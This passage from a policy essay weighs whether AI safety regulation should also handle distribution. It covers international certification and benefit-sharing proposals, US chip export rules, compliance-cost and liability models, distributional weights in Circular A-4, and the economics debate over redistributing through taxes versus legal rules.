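Trade can also be the inducement. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country might have to license training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations (a hundredth of the threshold in New York's RAISE Act), the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries.

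The organisation could also make joining cheaper. A small country could ask it to monitor local AI companies, which would spare the country the expense of building a technical agency. The country would still have to impose any penalties itself.

Treaties are often weakly enforced because a state that punishes an offender loses trade, and each state would rather leave the job to others. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic and a strong version of the scheme. In the basic version, participating countries choose to restrict trade with uncertified ones. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Enforcement is then automatic, and countries would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the strong version would need more political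 will at the outset, and that it could collapse if a few large markets left.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) applies the same principle to chips. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

#### Offers and threats

A state that turns down certification could lose trade it already has, whereas turning down a gift leaves it no worse off. The threat of losing trade is therefore easier to call coercion, and it works by lowering M. Critics of linkage can fairly say that some of the "benefits" in these schemes are things states could buy freely until the scheme's founders restricted them.

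Defenders of trade restrictions can argue that every country may refuse products it considers dangerous, as the EU does when its AI Act keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the European market. This argument is strong when the import itself is risky, but weaker when a country bans a harmless product because someone in an uncertified country used AI to design it, or refuses to sell chips that a buyer wants for weather forecasting. In those cases the restriction is a means of pressure, and its defenders have to argue that the danger from unregulated frontier AI justifies it.

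How coercive a scheme is also depends on what it asks for. O'Keefe would limit the common standards to catastrophic risks, which would make it harder for a powerful member to add demands about cloud contracts or votes at the United Nations. He also wants procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone. Trager and colleagues would give countries without frontier AI seats on the organisation's board, though they also suggest reserving places for the most advanced AI states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for the most advanced nuclear states. These safeguards may not satisfy recipients whose main aim is self-determination.

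### A shared institution or a condition

The proposal that most closely combines safety and benefits is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would prohibit all other training runs above a threshold (the suggested figure is 10²⁴ operations) and would share the consortium's results equitably.

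The consortium would start with narrow scientific systems, perhaps for finding medical treatments. It could share a discovery with an additional member at almost no cost. If it later built safe general-purpose systems, members would share the economic gains. Non-members, and members that broke the rules, would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

This arrangement makes the exchange simple. States give up dangerous development and receive the products of a safer laboratory. But the people who decide whether a system is safe enough to release would also decide when members get their benefits, and members waiting for a cancer drug would have a reason to press for a shorter review. Wide membership could also endanger the laboratory's secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest letting every state join the ban while admitting only vetted researchers to the most advanced work.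 They do not address whether governments would accept the ban.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed many such proposals and drafted terms for a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which governments would have to pause development of a model if public AI safety institutes found its risks unacceptable. They call benefit sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining, but the treaty terms they list include neither. Negotiators could therefore agree on the safety rules first and settle the incentives in a separate text. This would suit people who want separate instruments but accept that states need a reason to sign.

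*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes "controlled" sharing of computing power, algorithms, data and applications with developing countries, along with international management of the same resources to prevent misuse. It models the sharing on the World Trade Organization's provisions on technology transfer.

The United States could also make separate deals without a new organisation. It might give an ally monitored access to an unreleased model if the ally tightened its security, or give a rival defensive technology if the rival stopped a dangerous project.

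| Proposal | Main benefit of taking part | Consequence of breach | How safety and benefits are joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Subsidised AI, computing capacity or cash | Expulsion and loss of chips and software | One agreement, with benefits for compliant members |
| Trager and colleagues | Trade with certified countries | Loss of certification and trade | A condition; technology sharing could have its own body |
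| Belfield | Advanced chips | Loss of chip imports | A condition attached to trade |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | A share of discoveries and profits | Export controls | One institution for both |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Lower risk | Enforcement by member states | Safety terms only |
| Separate American deals | Negotiated case by case | Withdrawal of the benefit | A condition in each deal |

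### American chip exports

The closest official practice to these proposals is American export control, which makes access to chips depend on security terms. A more restrictive policy, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls a "strategy of control", would keep the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies. The Commerce Department described a less restrictive aim when it issued new chip rules in November 2026. It said it wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes without letting others exploit sensitive technology against the United States, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

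The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With some exceptions, exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates.

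The controls continue after the chips are delivered. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre later starts providing the restricted access, it needs American permission even for chips it has already installed. Exporters are also expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. Although the United States cannot recall a chip, it can threaten to cut off the owner's future supplies.

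Most of these terms bind companies, but governments are under pressure too. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions. At about the same time, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The timing does not establish that American pressure was the reason.

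The rule shows that a government can attach lasting conditions to AI hardware, but it is weaker evidence for a safety bargain because its main conditions concern who uses the computing power. A data centre could meet them while renting its chips to a careless developer from an approved country.

### Whether providers would keep their word

American policy also shows why a recipient might doubt a long-term promise. The November rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 but the government never enforced. The November rule also abolished an authorisation route for approved data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel joined an American-led diplomatic framework on AI in January 2026. Yet Israeli chip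 designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new rule, and Holland & Knight warns that those without a separate approval face immediate disruption. These changes may have had good security reasons, but a country that had spent years building a safety regime in exchange for chips would want firmer guarantees.

The problem could get worse as AI improves. States usually keep promises partly because they want future deals. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, which is uncertain. A country whose AI systems could do nearly all its work might need little from its partners, and one with an overwhelming military advantage might not fear their anger.

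Providers could make their promises more believable by setting aside or delivering some benefits early. They could put money in an account controlled by a third party, or exchange small concessions for small commitments and gradually increase both. They could also give recipients a share in decisions about advanced AI before it exists. But a benefit the provider cannot take back no longer gives the recipient a reason to comply, and some irrevocable benefits, such as model weights, could spread dangerous capabilities. Money held by a third party avoids part of this problem, because neither side can seize it by breaking the agreement.

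Revocable benefits make recipients dependent on the provider. A hospital system that runs on foreign cloud computing is vulnerable to any dispute between the two governments, even one unrelated to safety. Recipients could ask for several suppliers, a long notice period and training to build their own systems. They could also insist that an independent panel decide whether they had broken the rules, since a provider that made this decision alone could invent a breach whenever the benefits became expensive. A state that controlled the only supply of chips could easily ignore the panel's ruling, so recipients would still be safer if the agreement included a second supplier.

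## The case for treating safety and distribution together

A country that accepts safety commitments in return for access to AI still depends on the states and companies that supply it, and may have little say in which risks they take. Advocates of joint treatment want to change who makes those decisions. They argue that a few owners decide both who profits from AI and what dangers everyone else faces, and that unequal ownership is easier to prevent than to undo. They also think that every safety rule shifts burdens and advantages from some people to others, and that a safety regulator therefore cannot leave distribution to somebody else.

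### Concentrated control

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument from concentration. The report, written for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". It lists six main developers: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft backs OpenAI, while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. A newcomer would need huge amounts of computing power and data, which the largest companies already control. The list was still largely accurate in September 2026, when five of the six signed the White House accord.

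The managers of these companies decide how long to test a model and whether to delay its release when the tests go badly. If they take a large risk and it pays off, most of the extra profit goes to the owners. If it goes wrong, many of the victims may be people who own no shares and never agreed to the risk. That is unfair to them, and it also makes harm more likely, because the people making the decision would bear only part of it.

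A corrective tax or strict liability could deal with this problem even if a single company controlled the industry, but concentration makes it harder for a government to impose either. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how companies gain influence over their regulators. A regulator needs more detailed knowledge as an industry becomes more complex, but American agencies are short of AI experts. Companies offer their expertise, along with advice that favours their interests. They also have far more at stake in any one rule than an ordinary citizen, so they put more effort into shaping it. Outside auditors may not solve the problem, since *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites economic work showing that companies can capture auditors too.

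Data centres are a local example of risk and money going to different people. In Memphis, community groups have opposed the pollution from an xAI data centre near historically Black neighbourhoods that already had elevated risks of cancer and asthma. The AI Now Institute says that data centres can also raise local energy costs, and that companies often demand tax breaks before they agree to build. A council that approves such a project is making a decision about both health and money. Residents might reasonably object if separate officials assessed the jobs and the asthma cases, and neither had the authority to refuse the project.

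However, spreading control more widely would not always make people safer. Suppose each of six developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 6%. With 60 equally dangerous developers it would be about 45%, and the regulator would have ten times as many companies to inspect. Small companies may be unable to build the most dangerous models, so the real increase could be much smaller. But someone worried about catastrophe might still prefer a few closely supervised companies to many independent ones. A government could keep the number of developers low and still share control over them, for instance through public board seats or partial public ownership.

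Brennan and her co-authors think the best-known accounts of AI risk, including those about human extinction, are often remote from people's material lives. They would put more effort into organising workers, opposing harmful data centres and stopping companies from using personal data to set individual prices and wages. They do not propose adding distributive clauses to laws meant to prevent catastrophe. Their account of who holds power supports treating safety and distribution together, but they would probably want a joint regulator to have different priorities from those in most existing safety laws.

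### Who pays for a safety rule

A safety rule determines who pays for precautions, whom they protect and which companies can afford to compete. Suppose a law requires audits and reports that cost $5 million a year, whatever the size of the company. This is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion but 5% for one with sales of $100 million, so the law gives the larger company an advantage.

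Legislators can reduce this advantage by exempting smaller companies, as New York does with its revenue and computing thresholds. Both thresholds affect competition, but they affect safety differently. A computing threshold exempts models that are probably less capable, while a revenue threshold can exempt a dangerous model because its developer is small. New York limits this problem by imposing some duties on every developer above the computing threshold.

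The American laws on frontier AI are too new to show how compliance costs affect competition. The best available comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews several studies of its cost. One found that technology companies' profits fell by 2.1%. Another found that companies stored 26% less data, but their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6% because data was a small part of their total costs. According to the review, the finding that small firms bore the cost and large ones benefited from the resulting market concentration is more reliable than any of these figures.

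Faivre and Cen explain that small firms are at a disadvantage because a large company can hire a compliance team, whereas a small one has to pay consultants or spend time building the expertise itself. They consider this a reason to use taxes, since companies of every size already know how to file them. Their argument supports keeping safety and distribution separate more than it supports treating them together, although taxing a company does not establish whether its model is safe.

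The evidence from privacy law probably overstates the problem for frontier AI. The GDPR covers a vast number of ordinary businesses, while the New York and California laws cover a small group of developers. Still, choosing whom to exempt gives a government considerable power. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends tiered duties like those in India's data protection law, under which the government designates the large processors that must meet the strictest requirements. It also warns that the government could use this power for other purposes. A safety agency with a wide distributive mandate could likewise misuse its discretion by exempting the companies it favoured.

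### Where weak rules can backfire

Many companies that sell AI services adapt a general-purpose model made by another company. A regulator must decide which company should be responsible for safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this choice as a game. A general-purpose developer moves first and decides how much to spend on performance and safety. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as health care, and can improve it further. The two companies share the revenue.

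In the simplest version, each unit of safety adds one unit of revenue, and each company receives half. A company that adds x units of safety pays x². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units, the point beyond which more safety would cost it more than its half of the added revenue. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds this level, but the rule lets the developer spend nothing on safety, because the specialist must then make up the whole 0.4 before it can sell anything. As a result, safety falls by a fifth. The table shows each company's profit from safety under the model's assumptions, excluding what it earns from performance.

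| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.2000 | 0.0400 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The weak rule makes the product less safe and moves profit from the specialist to the developer. The stronger rule, which covers both companies, doubles safety and leaves each with more profit than it had without regulation. Each company would like the other to spend more on safety, but neither could rely on a promise to do so unless the law enforced it.

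Laufer and colleagues show that weak rules can backfire across a wide range of costs. This happens only when the required level is no higher than the market would reach anyway, and it does not happen when the rule covers the developer alone. New York's and California's laws regulate the companies that train frontier models, so they are less exposed to this problem.

The backfiring does not occur in the newer model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026), which adds competition between specialists and lets each bargain with the developer over the fee. In this model, a minimum standard for either level of the industry increases safety. Without regulation, the developer may spend too little on safety because its fees do not reflect the full value of its safety work to other companies. But very strict standards reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI or drive the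 developer out of the market.

The disagreement shows how much the backfiring result depends on assumptions about competition and bargaining. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks and covers more ordinary failures that companies can reduce with more training data, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. Both models still support the claim that a regulator should consider who carries each duty, but they give less support to the broader case for treating safety and distribution together. In the Laufer model, a regulator interested only in safety would also reject the weak rule, without considering who made the profit.

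### Rules that other countries write

Poorer countries may have the same complaint as small firms if larger countries write the rules without them. Blomquist and colleagues compare these countries' position to that of developing countries in climate negotiations, which feared that limits on emissions would slow their industrialisation. In response, the United Nations climate convention included the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which some countries are expected to do more than others. Postcolonial critics have objected to climate policies that assign equal responsibility for a problem countries did not cause equally, and they might object to AI rules on the same grounds if a few countries create most of the danger.

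The licensing threshold in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme could disadvantage countries that are trying to catch up. The leading companies trained models well above the threshold before any such licence existed. A developer in a country that was catching up would need permission to do what its American competitors had done freely, and its government would have to pay for the licensing.

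Some people answer that safe AI could eventually make every country so much richer that these costs would hardly matter. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that governments of poorer countries can rely on this. Countries that have no part in developing AI or writing its safety rules may miss its early benefits and lose their say in later decisions. Gordon LaForge, a policy writer they quote, similarly argues that populations with little influence over AI policy are more likely to be exposed to AI's risks.

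Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are sceptical of the linkage proposals for a related reason. If the United States and China distribute AI to win allies, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, which they call the "Global Majority", may gain some access while becoming more dependent on one side or the other. Wiaterek and Snoeij want these countries to bargain together and use what leverage they have. India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, and might ask for the means to develop frontier systems locally as well as access to finished ones.

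Exempting poorer countries could do more damage in an AI treaty than in a climate treaty. One more coal-fired power station adds only slightly to global emissions, but a single AI model could cause a catastrophe wherever it was trained. Exempting dangerous models in poorer countries would also give companies a reason to move there. A fairer treaty could apply the same standard to dangerous models everywhere, require rich countries to pay for testing and give other countries a vote on the standard. Defenders of separation could accept the payments as a separate policy, but the vote is harder to separate because it changes who writes the safety rule.

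### Shaping ownership early

In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, a Collective Intelligence Project essay, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue that governments should spread the opportunity to benefit from AI before its owners become extremely rich. They object to relying on policies such as the Windfall Clause, under which companies would promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. By the time the promise took effect, a company might be powerful enough to evade it. The clause would also leave in place whatever had made the company so dominant.

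The argument for treating safety and distribution together depends partly on how automation would affect politics. Business owners have usually needed workers, which has given workers some power to demand higher wages and public services. If AI could do most of the work, owners would have less reason to compromise. Inequality would then weaken ordinary citizens' political influence, making it harder for them to reduce inequality.

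Dependence on a supplier can build up in much the same way. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* draws on economic theory about switching costs, in which a company offers good terms until customers have built their operations around its product, and then raises prices. The AI Now Institute criticises cloud companies for automatically adding AI features to business software and charging more for it. If a government waits until hospitals and schools depend on one provider, it may also find safety rules hard to enforce against that provider, because suspending its model would close services.

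Huang and Manning suggest six kinds of policy:

- Help more people acquire an economic share in AI companies, and pay the people whose labour goes into AI better.
- Use incentives to direct AI towards needs such as education, health and farming.
- Share computing power internationally, support open-source AI and train more people to develop it.
- Make sure that a new system works in many languages, and that people can use it easily, before its release.
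- Build the public digital infrastructure that people need to benefit from it.
- Support applications that extend what workers can do instead of replacing them.

Most of these policies do not require a joint regulator. An education ministry can train developers, and a telecommunications agency can extend internet access. The overlap with safety is greatest when a company releases a model. If a law required language support before release, the company would have to meet safety and access conditions together. Open-source AI would bring the two aims into conflict, because publishing a model permanently widens access but also makes a dangerous capability impossible to withdraw. The need to weigh these effects against each other is the strongest reason predistribution gives for joint treatment.

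History gives mixed support to the claim that waiting would be too late. Huang and Manning point out that the American government broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue had peaked at just under 2% of the country's GDP, and that the British Crown eventually nationalised the East India Company, which had its own armies. Governments were able to act against these companies even after the companies had become very powerful. But neither company could have replaced most of the workforce, so the precedents may be less reassuring if AI can. Huang and Manning also concede that redistribution may still be necessary and that some predistributive policies would have drawbacks. Tax incentives for widely accessible AI assistants, for example, might temporarily slow growth if they drew investment away from products for large firms.

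### Counting some people's dollars for more

American federal agencies have had a way to include distribution directly in their decisions about rules. Before adopting a major rule, an agency normally compares its costs with its benefits. Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, explains how. Executive orders had long directed agencies to consider who gained and lost, and the 2003 version of the circular said analysts should describe these effects, according to a summary on the American Economic Association's website. But an ordinary analysis counted a dollar the same whoever received it.

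OMB changed this in November 2023. The new version, which began to apply in March 2024 according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), allowed agencies to use *distributional weights*. As McKenney, in *Updating Circular A-4*, explains, these weights reflect the idea that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. The weight for an income group was

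w = (y / m)^(−ε),

where y is the group's median income, m is the national median, and ε measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises.

This example sets ε to 1 for simplicity, so a group with half the national median income has a weight of 2, and a group with twice the median has a weight of 0.5. Suppose a rule on AI in consumer finance costs the richer group $100 million and prevents $80 million of losses in the poorer group. An ordinary analysis shows a net loss of $20 million, so the agency would normally reject the rule. With weights, the benefit counts as $160 million and the cost as $50 million, so the agency could justify adopting the rule with a single calculation that accounts for both the protection and its distribution.

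Supporters thought the older method hid important effects. Equitable Growth (2023), an American think tank, cited a 2019 proposal to restrict food assistance. The government's analysis described billions of dollars in cuts as a "transfer" from recipients to the government, so the main comparison of costs and benefits left out the hardship the cuts would cause.

The economist Kip Viscusi, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, advised it to drop the weights. *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* warns that the weights could make policy much less efficient when applied to property losses. The finance example shows why, because both groups would be better off if the government rejected the rule and instead transferred $90 million from the richer group to the poorer one. This is Hylland and Zeckhauser's argument again, and it works only if the government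 makes the transfer. To apply the weights, agencies would also need good data on the incomes of everyone affected. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) identifies problems with both data and modelling.

OMB kept the weights in the final version, but that version did not stay in force for long. President Trump revoked the order behind the revision, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. In Executive Order 14192, of 31 January 2025, he then directed OMB to withdraw the 2023 circular and restore the 2003 version. Agencies went back to describing distributive effects alongside the main calculation, which is closer to what defenders of separation recommend.

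Distributional weights are especially hard to apply to the risk of death. Analysts usually value a safety measure by asking how much people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk. Richer people can pay more, so if analysts used a separate figure for each group, saving a poor person would count for less. The weights push in the other direction. Suppose a person on half the median income would pay half as much as a person on the median. A weight of 2 would make the two lives count equally. If the poorer person would pay two-thirds as much, the same weight would make that person's life count for a third more. *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* questions whether the two effects cancel out. An agency could avoid the problem by deciding that every life counts equally, but that would be an ethical decision about distribution inside a safety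 rule.

### When compensation is not enough

Defenders of separation reply that governments should measure all these unequal effects and compensate the people who lose, but leave the safety rule alone. For example, a government could subsidise audits for small companies. This works well for financial losses, because money can replace them. Weakening the tests instead would leave everyone less safe, including the people the legislature wanted to help.

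The reply is weaker when a rule exposes some people to a much greater risk of death. Suppose a regulator must choose between two standards for AI systems that dispatch ambulances. Under the first, failures cause ten expected deaths a year, spread across ten million people, who each face a risk of one in a million. Under the second, failures cause nine expected deaths a year, all in a remote district of 9,000 people, who each face a risk of one in a thousand. The second standard saves one more life a year overall. A government could pay the district's residents for the extra risk, but the nine who died would get little from the payment. If the government paid only what people would accept, it would also pay least by placing the risk in poor districts.

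The regulator could instead set a maximum risk for any individual, even if this caused one more death in total. It would not need to know anyone's income or have authority over taxes. Separation can therefore be modified so that the safety regulator decides how to distribute physical risk while other bodies distribute income. Hylland and Zeckhauser allowed for something similar when people with the same income fare differently. But once officials accept that some distributive questions belong inside safety rules, they can no longer say that the regulator should consider only total harm.

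Money is also a poor substitute for power over decisions. A resident who receives a yearly payment from AI profits still has no say in whether a company releases a model that could kill her. If the company's owners also influence the government that makes the payments, she may hesitate to oppose them. A country that receives cash but has no vote on an international safety standard is in a similar position. Huang and Manning doubt that people with almost no share in an economy could keep defending their interests within it.

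A regulator could give the public a formal part in safety decisions, for example through elected board members, public hearings or a right to appeal. This could improve safety as well as fairness, because people who face a danger may notice failures that engineers and shareholders overlook. It could also make the regulator slower, and members chosen to represent workers or consumers might approve a risky model in return for jobs or lower prices. A legislature could limit such bargaining by letting these members vote on how much risk is acceptable while leaving payments and subsidies to another body.

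## Whether taxes and transfers can do the distributive work

A legislature that keeps payments out of its safety rules assumes that taxes redistribute more efficiently than legal rules do, and that the government will actually use taxes to redistribute. Critics have disputed Kaplow and Shavell's case for the first assumption since the 1990s. The second depends on political practice, and AI may make it less likely to hold, because most governments rely heavily on taxing wages.

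### People who differ in more than income

In Kaplow and Shavell's 1994 model, everyone is equally good at avoiding accidents. *Taxes Versus Legal Rules as Instruments for Equity* (Sanchirico 1997) changes only this assumption, so that some people have to spend more than others to reduce a risk by the same amount. The government cannot see who these people are, but it can see who causes accidents. Sanchirico would set damages a little below the harm done if worse-off people tend to cause more accidents, and a little above it if better-off people do.

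Sanchirico's argument relies on the fact that small departures from an efficient rule waste very little. Suppose that raising damages by x% above the harm moves $100x to worse-off people and wastes $x². An increase of 1% then moves $100 and wastes $1, while one of 50% moves $5,000 and wastes $2,500. A government that cares at all about equality should therefore make at least a small change, even if it already has the best possible income tax. Sanchirico accepts that damages should not depend on the parties' incomes, and wants one level for everybody, chosen with equality in mind.

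Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, replied that this adjustment could just as easily help the rich. They imagine equally wealthy yacht owners, some clumsier than others. The clumsy owners are worse off because they keep damaging their own property, so Sanchirico's reasoning favours lower damages for yacht accidents. This holds even if the victims are poor fishermen, whom the government would compensate through the income tax. To know whether to raise or lower damages, the government would need to know how people's skill at avoiding accidents relates to their earning ability, and it can observe neither. If the best adjustment is small, a government that guesses may also overshoot and do more harm than good.

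According to Liscow (2014), in *Reducing Inequality on the Cheap*, Sanchirico answered in 2012 that economists also know little about the best income tax, and that uncertainty does not make inaction the best policy. This is a fair theoretical point, but it gives an AI regulator little guidance. A company with weak engineers might be the equivalent of a clumsy yacht owner, but few people who want AI law to reduce inequality want to reduce the damages that company owes. A regulator dealing with catastrophic risk is also unlikely to know what the efficient rule is, so it cannot be sure that relaxing the rule slightly would cause only a small loss.

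Avraham, Fortus and Logue (2004), in *Revisiting the Roles of Legal Rules and Tax Rules in Income Redistribution*, argue that the same differences between people are also a problem for redistribution through taxes. Kaplow and Shavell's proof relies on replacing a redistributive rule with an efficient one and adjusting taxes so that nobody loses. If people with the same income differ in how careful or accident-prone they are, a single tax schedule cannot do this. The tax authority would need to know how much each person had spent on avoiding accidents and how much harm each had caused, and Avraham and colleagues call such a tax practically impossible. They still prefer taxes as the main tool for redistribution, because legal rules affect only the people they cover, and parties to a contract can often adjust the price to cancel a rule's effect.

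### Choosing between equally efficient rules

Liscow describes a case where a legal rule can redistribute without reducing efficiency. A legislature must decide whether a polluting factory pays for all the harm it causes or only for harm caused negligently. Under a negligence rule, the factory cuts pollution just enough to meet the legal standard and pays its neighbours nothing. Under strict liability, it cuts pollution by the same amount, because cutting more would cost more than it saved in damages, but it also pays for the remaining harm. The neighbours, who are usually poorer than the owners, therefore have more money under strict liability, and the government can tax the rich less to support them.

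The payments to the neighbours do not depend on their incomes, so the rule gives them no reason to work less. Taxes do discourage work and investment. Liscow averages a range of estimates and reckons that about a third of each extra dollar of tax is wasted. If the factory pays its neighbours $9 million, the government avoids about $3 million of waste from raising the money through taxes.

This works best when the two groups are large, differ greatly in income and rarely change members. If compensation attracts people to live beside factories, or a harsher rule stops investors from building useful ones, the rule has costs of its own. When these effects are large, Liscow accepts that Kaplow and Shavell may be right. He also agrees with them that courts should not vary damages by each party's income.

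A legislature could face a similar choice when deciding how to hold AI developers liable for accidents. If negligence and strict liability produced equally safe systems, it could choose strict liability because the owners of AI companies are probably richer than the average victim. The distributive benefit would be smaller if developers passed the cost on to their customers, or if most of the victims were banks and other large firms. Liability also works less well for a catastrophe, because a developer cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

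### Costs that people may not notice

Kaplow and Shavell assume that people respond to an expected legal cost as they would to a tax of the same size. On that assumption, a 2% chance of paying an extra $500,000 in damages would discourage work as much as a $10,000 tax. Jolls (1998) doubts this in *Behavioral Economics Analysis of Redistributive Legal Rules* because people tend to be too optimistic about their own risks. In the studies she cites, people rated their chances of misfortunes such as car accidents as 20% to 80% lower than the average person's. Someone who thought the 2% risk was 1% would respond as they would to a $5,000 tax.

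People may also think about taxes and damages differently. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 88% of participants said they would still buy a $10 theatre ticket after losing a $10 bill, but only 46% would replace a lost $10 ticket. The loss was the same, but people seemed to count only the lost ticket against their entertainment budget. Jolls suggests that people subtract tax directly from their pay but see damages as a cost of having an accident. A redistributive rule might then discourage work less than a tax that redistributed the same amount.

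She says nobody has the evidence to settle the question. Insurance could also weaken the effect by turning an uncertain loss into a regular premium. Her argument applies mainly to individuals, because firms in competitive markets lose money if they misjudge their costs. Frontier developers have few competitors, so some might misjudge their liability for years. But a developer that underestimated its liability would also spend too little on safety, which would be a bad result for a safety law even if the developer's staff worked harder.

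### How much of the law the doctrine covers

The economist Dan Usher thinks the double distortion is real but applies to very few laws. *Why the Legal System is Not Necessarily Less Efficient* (Usher 2011) gives the example of parking fines that rise with income. These work like an extra income tax and also distort parking, so Kaplow and Shavell are right about them. Usher thinks they are wrong about laws that move a fixed amount from rich to poor, and about laws such as land reform or minimum wages, which change what people own or earn before tax.

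Usher measures the waste from taxation by what people spend on hiding income, instead of by how much less they work. In his simplest case, giving the poorest person another dollar costs the richest person

p = 1 / (1 − 2t),

where t is the existing tax rate. The cost rises with the tax rate because rich people hide more of their income.

| Existing tax rate | Cost to the richest person of $1 for the poorest | Cost if hiding income is twice as expensive |
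|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.25 | $1.11 |
| 25% | $2.00 | $1.33 |
| 40% | $5.00 | $1.67 |

Suppose that a law gives the poorest person $1 for every $3 it costs the richest. In the simplest case, the law is a better choice than higher taxes only if the tax rate is above 33%. If hiding income is twice as expensive, that threshold rises to 67%. A country with high taxes and widespread evasion might therefore benefit from redistributing partly through its laws.

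The result depends on these laws giving people no further reason to hide income. Usher's example is a law that lets anyone sleep on park benches, which rich people may dislike but cannot avoid by lying to the tax collector. But if a law burdens people more as they become richer, it may give them a reason to earn less, and his basic model excludes that response. Kaplow and Shavell's objection therefore still applies wherever taxes mainly discourage work.

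None of these critics makes a good case for safety rules that treat companies differently just because some are richer. Their arguments do rule out the claim that redistribution through law is always worse than redistribution through taxes and transfers. Governments may reasonably choose on distributive grounds between rules that prevent harm equally well, and Jolls thinks even the standard economic view may allow this. Taxes remain the better starting point for general redistribution if the government collects them and pays out the money. Kaplow and Shavell's 2000 article leaves politics and institutions aside, so it does not address whether governments do so.

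### Compensation for Chinese imports

American trade policy provides a test. Economists have long argued that a country gains from trade overall and can use some of the gain to compensate the workers who lose. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared American local labour markets that faced different amounts of Chinese competition between 1990 and 2007. Where imports per worker rose by an extra $1,000 over a decade, yearly household wage and salary income fell by about $549 per working-age adult relative to less exposed places, while government transfers rose by only about $58 per resident.

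The two figures are not directly comparable, because residents include children and pensioners. Even allowing for this, transfers replaced only a small part of the lost wages. Most of the increase came from medical, retirement and disability benefits. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, accounted for about 23 cents of the $58.

This comparison shows that the United States had a separate instrument for compensation and hardly used it. In that situation, Hylland and Zeckhauser would pursue distributive goals through programmes as well as taxes. The comparison does not measure what people everywhere saved on cheaper goods, and it does not rule out that taxes could have paid for more.

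Still, putting distributive terms into an AI safety law would not solve the equivalent problem for AI. Most workers who lose their jobs to AI will lose them because employers adopt it, whether or not its developer passed a safety test. A better response to the trade evidence might be to enact payments in advance, with a trigger such as a fall in employment, so that displaced workers do not have to wait for a new law. If the payments were uniform, workers would also not have to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI.

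### A tax base that depends on wages

If AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, governments will have less to tax at their usual rates. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labour could raise, as a share of the economy's output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

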